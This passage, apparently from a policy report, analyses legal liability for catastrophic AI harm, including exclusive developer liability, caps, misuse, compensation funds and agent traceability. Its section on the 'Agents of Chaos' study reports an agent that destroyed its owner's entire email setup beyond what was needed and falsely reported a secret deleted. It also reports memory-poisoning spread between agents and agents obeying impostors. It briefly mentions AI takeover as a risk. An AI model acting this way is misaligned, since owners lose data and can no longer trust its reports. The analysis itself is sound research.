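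This only works if the developer or its insurer can pay. If the developer had $3 billion and no insurance, it would expect to lose only $20 million and would leave the flaw in place. With a $5 billion cap, an accurate premium would be about $33 million before the insurer's costs, which is still too low to make the developer fix the flaw. A $20 billion cap would give it enough reason to do so, as long as its insurer could estimate the risk and would lower the premium once the flaw was gone.

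### Would deployers and users become careless?

Channelling works less well when someone other than the liable party can take the cheapest precautions. Suppose there are only 500 deployments, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the $9 billion loss. The expected loss is now $45 million, so the $50 million fix would cost more than it saves. The deployers and users could prevent the loss by following the rules, at a total cost of $10 million. But they have no financial reason to do so if they will never owe the victims anything.

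A developer facing the whole $45 million would have a strong reason to make deployers and users follow the rules. It could offer discounts to deployers that keep the check on, or build the service so that nobody can turn the check off. This works well for deployers, who have a contract with the developer. It works less well for users, whom the developer may never deal with, and for anyone who runs published weights on their own machines.

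The nuclear treaties also let an operator recover its losses under a contract. The model bill bans contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability, so it would rule this out even if a deployer had fairly agreed to pay for breaking a clear safety rule. A narrower ban that allowed such agreements would be better.

Deployers would still have some reason to be careful under the model bill, because victims could sue them for negligence. But most victims would probably sue only the developer if it could pay, since they wouldn't have to prove that it had been careless. The bill mentions claims between developers but leaves unclear whether a developer could recover part of the damages from a careless deployer. A right to do so, as in oil spill law, would do much to fix deployers' weak incentive to be careful.

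Governments can also punish carelessness without making the careless party compensate victims. The US government covers the private companies that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities for up to $16.6 billion per accident. But the department can fine these contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who knowingly and wilfully break those rules can face criminal charges. Ordinary nuclear plants, meanwhile, need a licence. Neither AI proposal includes fines for careless deployers, although Trout says that liability and insurance can't fully replace regulation. Ramakrishnan agrees that liability alone isn't enough, and wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

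### What about attackers?

If a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a biological weapon, the group is the main wrongdoer, and making the developer pay for all the harm can look unfair. Nuclear law accepts a similar result, partly because terrorists rarely pay compensation. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their security was inadequate, and think AI companies should likewise be held responsible for misuse. The Paris Convention goes further and holds an operator liable for a terrorist attack even if its security was excellent.

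The comparison is imperfect because a reactor operator has to keep attackers out of one place, while an AI developer sells access to strangers and may be unable to tell which are dangerous. Trout acknowledges in his 2025 article that insurers have more trouble reducing losses from crime and deliberate misuse. One reason is that better security at one company can make others more attractive targets.

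The model bill is unclear about misuse. The institute's summary gives help with a biological weapon as an example of what the law should cover, and the bill rules out the defence that an AI model acted autonomously. But the bill doesn't say whether a criminal's act is a defence, and it applies only to harm "caused by" a model. After an attack with such a weapon, a developer would certainly argue that the terrorists had caused the deaths. If legislators want developers to pay in such cases, they should say so in the law.

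Read literally, Trout's proposal to make the developer the only party that anyone can sue would protect the terrorists from civil claims. An AI law would need an exception for deliberate wrongdoers, at least so that the developer or its insurer could recover some of the compensation from them.

The oil spill defence could be a useful compromise for misuse. A developer would have to pay victims promptly, and would get its money back only if it proved that a stranger was the sole cause and that it had taken precautions against foreseeable misuse. But a court would rarely call a terrorist the sole cause if the model had given essential help. For the defence to be of much use, the law would have to drop the word "sole" or define it narrowly.

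### Who is the developer of a modified model?

Suppose a large company publishes a model's weights. Two years later, a startup trains the model further and removes its safeguards, and a criminal uses the startup's version to shut down a power grid. Because the attack happened within five years of the release, the model bill makes the large company strictly liable if this was reasonably foreseeable. The startup is exempt unless it has itself done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Victims could still sue the startup for negligence, but they might not collect much.

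It seems odd to exempt the startup that removed the safeguards and make the large company that built them pay. The best argument for the rule is that the large company chose to publish the weights, knew that others could remove the safeguards, and is much more likely to be able to pay. But it can't recall the weights or monitor the startup, so the rule would discourage companies from publishing weights at all. That might be good or bad, depending on how dangerous the model is.

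The five-year limit may also conflict with the bill's general rule, which makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, with no time limit based on release. The general rule also counts a company that released weights as part of the chain. A court would have to decide whether the five-year limit overrides the general rule or only adds to it. If the limit overrides the rule, victims of an attack in the sixth year could collect nothing from the large company under the bill.

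Under the bill, the chain also includes the developer of any model from which another was "distilled" (trained to imitate the first model's answers), even if that developer didn't give permission. If a competitor secretly distilled a frontier developer's model, the frontier developer could therefore be liable for the resulting model, unless a court thought its contribution was too remote. The frontier developer could do something to detect and block such copying, but probably not enough to justify making it pay for the whole disaster.

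Trout doesn't discuss which company would pay if one developer modified another's model. A workable rule of exclusive liability would have to choose one, perhaps by holding the original developer liable until another company registered as the developer of the modified version and showed that it was insured. If a startup modified the model without registering, the original developer would remain liable.

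National borders make this harder. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. The company's responsibility at home would be fairly clear, but Meta's would not. The nuclear treaties address such problems by making one party liable and having one country's courts hear the claims. But Faure and Vanden Borre cite a calculation that more than half of the world's nuclear capacity at the time was in countries outside the treaties.

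### Do caps leave victims short?

The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits liability for an accident at one reactor to about $16.3 billion. Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, little more than half of the damage. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners don't pay for the insurance that the worst accidents would require.

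Trout replies that every company's liability is already capped in practice, since a company can't pay more than it has. A legal cap set well above that amount, with insurance covering the full cap, would leave victims better off. This argument is correct but incomplete, and it explains why the victims in the $9 billion case do better under his proposal with a $20 billion cap than under a bill with no cap.

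But a cap hurts victims more when it comes with exclusive liability. If the developer's cap is $5 billion, the victims lose the other $4 billion and can't sue the deployer for any of it, however rich or careless the deployer was. A law could avoid this by letting victims sue other careless parties for losses above the cap. Insurers might then charge those parties more for cover, which would reduce the benefit of channelling.

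The government could make up the difference instead. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support private AI companies in this way, since AI doesn't always provide the clear public benefit that people expect from vaccines or renewable energy. Trout argues that a cap much higher than $200 billion wouldn't lead to more care, but nobody has measured how much developers would spend on safety under different caps.

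### One operator and one site

Kierans and colleagues mention Kapoor's objection that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the comparison to be useful, because weapons have centralised control and clear physical limits. They reply that they are comparing AI with civilian nuclear power instead. This reply doesn't help much here, since a power station also has one operator and clear physical limits. A popular AI model may run in thousands of places at once, controlled by companies its developer has never heard of.

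Still, the law partly creates the single nuclear operator. Under the Paris Convention, the operator is whichever company the authorities designate or recognise. American law treats a plant with several small reactors as one reactor when calculating the second layer of cover, if the plant meets certain size limits. Nuclear liability can also cover dangerous material outside the site, such as fuel on a truck. A government could similarly require every frontier model to have a named, insured developer before its release.

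Making the developer pay would work best for models that stay on the developer's servers. The rule would be much harder to enforce for published or stolen weights, because people can copy them and change them until nobody recognises the original. Investigators can usually trace a radiation leak to a particular plant, but they may not be able to tell whose model carried out an attack, and then the rule wouldn't help the victims.

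## What can be done when no contributor can be singled out?

A rule that makes the developer pay can work only if a particular developer's model did the damage. With two kinds of harm, victims may have no such developer to sue, even if investigators learn everything that happened. First, AI agents with different owners can cause harm by reacting to one another, even though each works properly. Second, many lawful decisions about AI, made over years, can add up to a harm that no single one would have caused.

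### When agents react to one another

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI agent to buy saline, and each hospital normally orders 1,000 bags a week. Suppliers have 210,000 bags, enough for just over two weeks. When news comes of a delayed shipment, every agent orders three weeks' supply, as a prudent buyer might. The first 70 orders use up the stock, so the other 30 hospitals get nothing. Their patients go without treatment, although suppliers had enough saline to fill every hospital's usual order.

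A court would have trouble finding a defective product. An agent that stocks up when supplies look uncertain is working as intended, and testing one agent alone would reveal nothing wrong. The EU's Product Liability Directive requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of connecting a product to others. This helps an injured patient, who would still have to show that a particular agent was less safe than people could expect.

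Nobody intended the shortage either, and a lack of intent matters most under laws against conspiracy. American law on price fixing, for example, requires an agreement between competitors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price without communicating with each other.

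Causation is just as hard to establish. If any one hospital had placed its usual order, 29 others would still have received nothing, so almost no patient could show under the but-for test that a particular hospital caused their harm. Under the NESS test, each order that the suppliers filled would probably count as a factual cause. But a court would then ask whether one hospital should have foreseen what 99 other agents would do.

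How hard it is to find a defendant depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three arrangements. One organisation may run every agent, several may put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation that runs every agent is an obvious defendant, and the operator of a shared environment is a plausible one. On the open internet, there may be nobody who can control the risk.

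Delegation between AI agents also makes it harder to single out one contributor. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), an agent that coordinates others is nominally in charge but has little access to their reasoning, while the agents under it control the action without information about the wider context. *Operational Agency* describes platforms where an agent may learn a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, each with its own developer and user. It may then be impossible to trace the agent's conduct to any one person's choices.

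The main objection is that somebody could usually have foreseen the danger. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that the law requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Panic buying is an old problem, so a hospital that lets software triple its orders without a person checking, or a marketplace that sets no limits, may well be careless.

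This objection is strong when a similar harm has happened before. After one saline shortage, nobody could call the next one unforeseeable. The objection is weaker for the first accident of its kind, or when a precaution works only if nearly everyone takes it.

### *Agents of Chaos*

Some evidence comes from real agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and almost complete control of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The paper reports eleven cases in which something went wrong.

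In one case, someone other than the agent's owner wanted a secret kept. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its owner's whole email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the data could still be recovered.

Shapira and colleagues name five candidates for blame: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the software framework that gave the agent unrestricted access, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose among the five, and say the answer would differ between psychology, philosophy and law.

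A court could narrow the list of possible defendants. The agent can't pay damages. The framework's developers look less responsible than their place on the list suggests, because the researchers chose to allow unrestricted access for the experiment. The person who made the request and the owner who left the access open are both plausible defendants in negligence, and the ordinary rules on dividing a loss could deal with a case like this.

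Another case is closer to the saline shortage because the problem spread between agents. Someone planted a set of rules in one agent's memory, in a document that outsiders could edit. The agent then shared the document's link with a second agent without being asked. This gave the attacker some influence over the second agent too. If the second agent had done damage, its owner might never have heard of the attacker.

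Most of the experiment's failures were errors by individual agents, often under deliberate pressure, and people initiated most of what the agents did. The experiment still doesn't show that agents can cause harm when all of them work properly. It gives stronger evidence that owners can lose control of an agent than that nobody is at fault when this happens.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. On the decisive route, a single event, such as a takeover by a vastly superior AI system, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption reinforce one another and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

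Fake videos might make people distrust official announcements. If a cyberattack later cut off the power, fewer people would follow emergency instructions, and more would die. The makers of the video tools would have contributed to those deaths, but so would the attackers, the power company and everyone who shared the videos.

The main objection is that voters, courts and companies respond to scandals and accidents, so harms accumulate only if they occur faster than people can fix them. Kasirzadeh describes a way this could happen, but nobody has measured how close any society is to that point.

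*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without an accident, an attack or any AI system trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens. A company that keeps paying for human labour loses business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. Laws that might have slowed the change become harder to pass as influence shifts from citizens to companies.

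Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that AI systems faithful to their users could warn them and help them organise. This objection is serious, especially as the change would be slow, but good advice doesn't remove the competitive pressure. A manager who understands the problem may still replace the staff because the firm would otherwise fail.

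Tort law offers almost no remedy for this. Courts don't compensate people for losing political influence, and taking business from a rival by using cheaper labour is lawful competition. The same decisions also produce benefits, such as cheaper medicine, and a court would have no way to weigh these against the harm. The saline shortage, by contrast, at least involves injured patients with medical records.

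### Treating several firms as one enterprise

There are several ways to pay for such harms, or prevent them, that depend less on finding one wrongdoer:

| Remedy | Who pays | How much | Where something similar exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability | Firms that act as a network | A share of the network's whole bill | A 1972 case about blasting caps |
| Shared residual liability | Other leading developers | A share based on how risky each firm is | Insurance and bank failures |
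| Compensation fund | An industry, or taxpayers | A levy or tax | Vaccines, coal, and accidents in New Zealand |
| Charge for past contributions | The largest contributors | A share based on measured contribution | Climate laws in Vermont and New York |
| Safety rules | Whoever has to comply | The cost of precautions, plus any fines | Stock exchanges |

In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner proposed enterprise liability for cases in which people and AI systems work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The law would attribute the harm to the whole operation, and the firms behind it would pay. A victim wouldn't have to show which person or AI system went wrong.

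*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law as a precedent for groups of AI agents. Someone harmed by a firm can sue the firm without having to find the responsible employee. The paper concludes that the problem of collective responsibility is tractable if governments create similar structures for groups of agents.

A firm has assets, managers and a registered address before anything goes wrong, but a group of agents that met online may have none of these. Someone would have to decide afterwards whose agents belonged to the group and how much each owner should pay.

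A federal court in New York took a similar approach in *Hall v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (1972), where blasting caps had injured children in separate accidents and the children couldn't tell who had made the caps. The court let them proceed against six manufacturers (nearly the whole American industry) and their trade association, because the companies had cooperated on safety and labelling. It warned that the approach might be unreasonable for an industry with countless small producers.

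Enterprise liability would suit a developer, a deployer and a toolmaker that sell one service together and share the revenue. Each would have a reason to choose careful partners and set common standards, although sharing the damages would still weaken each firm's incentive to take care. Firms might also avoid useful cooperation to keep courts from treating them as a network.

It would not suit the 100 hospitals, which had no common plan and were competing for the same bags. Beckers and Teubner propose a collective fund for interconnected systems of that kind.

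### Making other developers cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

In the United States, state guaranty associations do something like this for insurance. If an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state contribute to its unpaid claims. The federal agency that insures bank deposits charges banks more if they look riskier.

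Suppose a developer can pay only $3 billion of the $9 billion loss, and the formula assigns 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the remainder to four other firms. They would pay $2.4 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.2 billion and $600 million.

Friedman mainly hopes that firms will watch each other, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. They might share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. Friedman suggests exempting such agreements from competition law.

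But firms also share the benefits of monitoring, which weakens each one's reason to pay for it. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the four firms will owe this $6 billion, they expect to pay $6 million in total. An inspection scheme that halved the risk would save them $3 million, but the largest contributor only $1.2 million. If the scheme cost $2 million, no firm would pay for it alone. The four would need an agreement or a mutual, which is at least realistic for such a small group.

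Another worry is moral hazard, because the firm that causes the disaster can leave part of the bill to others. Friedman's simplest answer is to make that firm exhaust its assets before anyone else pays. This preserves whatever incentive the firm already had to prevent a disaster but doesn't add to it. Friedman also considers sparing a firm from bankruptcy if its failure would set back safety research, and making it repay the others over time.

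Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure how big a firm is. A developer that doubled its spending on safety tests would owe as much as before. A better formula would include the results of outside inspections.

Shared residual liability also applies only after a court has found one firm liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It would help victims of a bankrupt developer but not the patients in the saline shortage. Legislators could extend it to catastrophes that an AI system clearly caused but nobody can trace to a developer, which would make it a compensation fund.

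### Compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays people who have suffered a certain kind of injury without requiring them to prove who was careless. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes such funds, financed at least partly by the industry, for AI claims that ordinary lawsuits can't handle.

Existing funds differ in who pays and what victims have to prove:

| Fund | Who pays | What a claimant has to show |
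|---|---|---|
| US vaccine injury programme | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease it prevents | An injury that a covered vaccine caused, or that the law presumes it caused |
| US black lung trust fund | Coal producers, through a tax on each ton | A disability from black lung, when no responsible coal company can be found or made to pay |
| New Zealand's accident scheme | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | An injury from an accident of almost any kind |

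The black lung fund is the closest precedent for an untraceable AI harm, because it pays miners when nobody can identify the responsible employer. It has repeatedly had to borrow from the US Treasury because the coal tax that funds it hasn't covered its costs.

Flat taxes like these do little to encourage care. A coal company pays the same tax per ton however dusty its mine is, so the tax may lead it to dig less coal but not to dig it more safely. New Zealand adjusts employers' levies for the risks of their industry and, for many firms, for their own claims. An AI fund could do the same, and also recover money from any contributor that later turned out to have been careless.

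A fund for AI would have to decide which injuries to cover. In the saline shortage, patients might not know that AI agents had placed the orders. New Zealand avoids this problem by covering accidents whatever their cause, but this requires a much larger scheme. It also generally bars injured people from suing for compensation.

Any fund would have trouble raising enough money. If AI companies had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a 1% levy would take nine years to raise $9 billion. A government would probably have to pay first and collect the levy afterwards. No fund can compensate people for gradual disempowerment claim by claim, because almost everyone would have the same claim.

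### Charging for past contributions

The climate superfund laws of Vermont and New York require fossil fuel companies to pay part of the cost of climate adaptation, such as better drains and flood defences. Companies must pay even if their activity was lawful, and the states don't have to prove carelessness or show which company's emissions caused a particular flood.

Vermont's *Climate Superfund Cost Recovery Program* makes a company liable if the fossil fuels it extracted or refined between 1995 and 2024 led to more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Affiliated companies count as one, and each is liable for the group's whole bill. A company can pay within six months or in nine yearly instalments.

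New York's law covers emissions from 2000 to 2024 and has the same threshold. It aims to collect $75 billion over 25 years. An earlier text from the New York State Senate includes that figure in the formula for each company's share, but in the current text, which FindLaw reproduces, the share depends only on the company's emissions above the first billion tons.

The formulas differ in who bears the share of small emitters. Suppose fossil fuels produced 100 billion tons of emissions over the period. Company A was responsible for 11 billion, Company B for 6 billion, and companies below the threshold for the rest. The state wants to recover $3 billion:

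| | New York's formula | Vermont's formula, on its most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | $2 billion | $330 million |
| Company B | $1 billion | $180 million |
| Left for the state | Nothing | $2.49 billion |

New York divides the full cost among the large emitters, so they also pay the shares of emitters below the threshold, while Vermont charges each large emitter only for its own share. The choice resembles the one between joint and several liability and purely several liability.

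The main purpose of both laws is to decide who pays. Neither gives companies much reason to change what they do now, because the periods they cover have ended. A company might cut its emissions if it expected more such laws, but a tax on future emissions would encourage that more directly.

Two federal courts have blocked New York's law. On August 31, 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that federal law overrides it and that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that she saw the law as imposing strict liability for global emissions, which the Clean Air Act does not allow states to do. A second court blocked the law in September on similar grounds, and the state is appealing both rulings (*New York appeals climate Superfund rulings*, 2026).

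Vermont's law faces similar challenges. At a March hearing, a lawyer for environmentalists and farmers argued that the federal government should have to show a concrete injury to get a state law struck down, as WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026) reports. The judge had not ruled by early September, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*.

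The US Supreme Court may settle the matter in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which was due to be argued in October. Winters (2026) notes in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* that a decision may not come until spring and could end all state efforts to make these companies pay for climate costs.

The New York rulings were about which government may impose such a charge, not whether billing companies by their contribution is fair. Congress could pass a similar law for AI without the same conflict between state and federal law. A state that billed AI companies for their worldwide activity might lose in court for the same reasons New York did.

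Measurement would be a bigger obstacle, because AI has no standard unit of harm comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide. Computing power is easy to count, but an operation used to design medicines doesn't do the same harm as one used for mass manipulation. A charge based on computing power or revenue would fall most heavily on the largest companies, whether or not they had done the most harm. It might still be a reasonable way to fund retraining or other help for people who lose out from AI.

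### Safety rules set in advance

Governments can also tell companies which precautions to take and punish those that don't, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gives four considerations for choosing between such rules and liability:

| Question | When it favours safety rules | Interacting agents | Slow accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
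| Who knows more about the risk? | When the regulator does | Each company knows its own agent, but only an overseer sees all of them | Governments probably have the best view of the whole economy |
| Can those responsible pay? | When the harm exceeds their assets | Often not, after a catastrophe | No |
| Would they face a successful lawsuit? | When the harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace | Doubtful | Almost certainly not |
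| What does the system cost to run? | Rarely, because courts act only after harm has happened | Favours liability | Favours liability |

The usual argument for liability is that companies know more than regulators about their own technology, but this advantage is much smaller when the danger comes from interactions among many companies' systems. Liability's lower administrative costs also matter little if nobody can win a lawsuit.

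The marketplace could have prevented the saline shortage with a rule limiting each hospital to twice its usual order. Orders would then have totaled at most 200,000 bags, and all of them could have been filled from stock. No hospital had much reason to limit its own order alone, since that would only have left more for the others. US regulators took this approach with share prices after the Flash Crash, when they required exchanges to pause trading in shares whose prices moved too sharply.

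Rules don't compensate anyone, so victims would still need a fund or insurance. Friedman warns that AI develops faster than regulators can write rules, so a requirement for models above a certain size could soon miss smaller models that are just as dangerous. Harm that accumulates slowly is even harder to regulate, because someone would have to decide how much automation or AI influence over politics is too much, and that decision belongs more to voters and legislatures than to safety inspectors.

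It's also unclear how much liability should remain for companies that follow the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes shielding certified developers from claims over users' misuse. It also considers a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer wasn't liable but a victim could try to prove otherwise. The weaker version is better because it gives developers some reason to deal with dangers that the rules missed. Shavell also expects rules and liability to usually work best together.

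### What better evidence could solve

Some harms have no obvious defendant only because the evidence is missing. Developers and deployers could give each agent an identifier that can be traced to a responsible person, and keep logs of its instructions and actions. If such a system had existed in July 2026, Hugging Face might not have had to wait for OpenAI to reveal whose agents had attacked it. Once people know the source, they can argue about fault. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

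Identifiers have to be hard to fake. In *Agents of Chaos*, people got agents to obey them by pretending to be the owner. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions, so a useful log would have to record those changes and be stored where the agent couldn't alter it. When one agent delegates a task to another, the records also need to show what each contributed. Kierans and colleagues stress that secrecy about how developers test their models makes it harder to establish liability, so logs kept only after a model's release aren't enough.

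Knowing which agent acted doesn't settle who is legally responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is responsible for it. They propose a system with a registry that ties each agent to a person or company. Businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but criminals would have no reason to register, and the paper lists participants outside the system among its limits.

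Some AI agents may have no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper suggests suing the agent itself, as maritime law allows with ships. If a ship's owner doesn't appear, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay a claim, and it could similarly seize an agent's money. But unlike a ship, which is valuable and can be in only one harbour, an agent may have little money and many copies. The idea would work better if agents had to deposit money or carry insurance before they could trade.

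Independent accident investigators could help where the evidence is spread across many companies. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of plane crashes and recommends changes, but doesn't decide who should pay. Federal law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. A similar body for AI could collect logs from every owner in the saline shortage, reconstruct the order of events, and propose the limit on orders. This would help prevent another shortage, but would do less to compensate victims unless they could use the underlying facts in court.

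Complete records would still leave some questions unanswered. Yao would compare each agent's actions with what its user had authorised, but in the saline shortage all 100 agents might have done exactly what their hospitals wanted. Mu and Najib could divide causal responsibility among the hospitals if someone estimated what would have happened had each agent acted differently. Logs record only what did happen, so investigators would need simulations to make those estimates, and the resulting shares wouldn't show that any hospital had been careless.

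Evidence helps even less with gradual disempowerment. A complete record of the companies that replaced workers and the governments that came to depend on AI revenue would contain millions of lawful decisions, many of them sensible for the people who made them.
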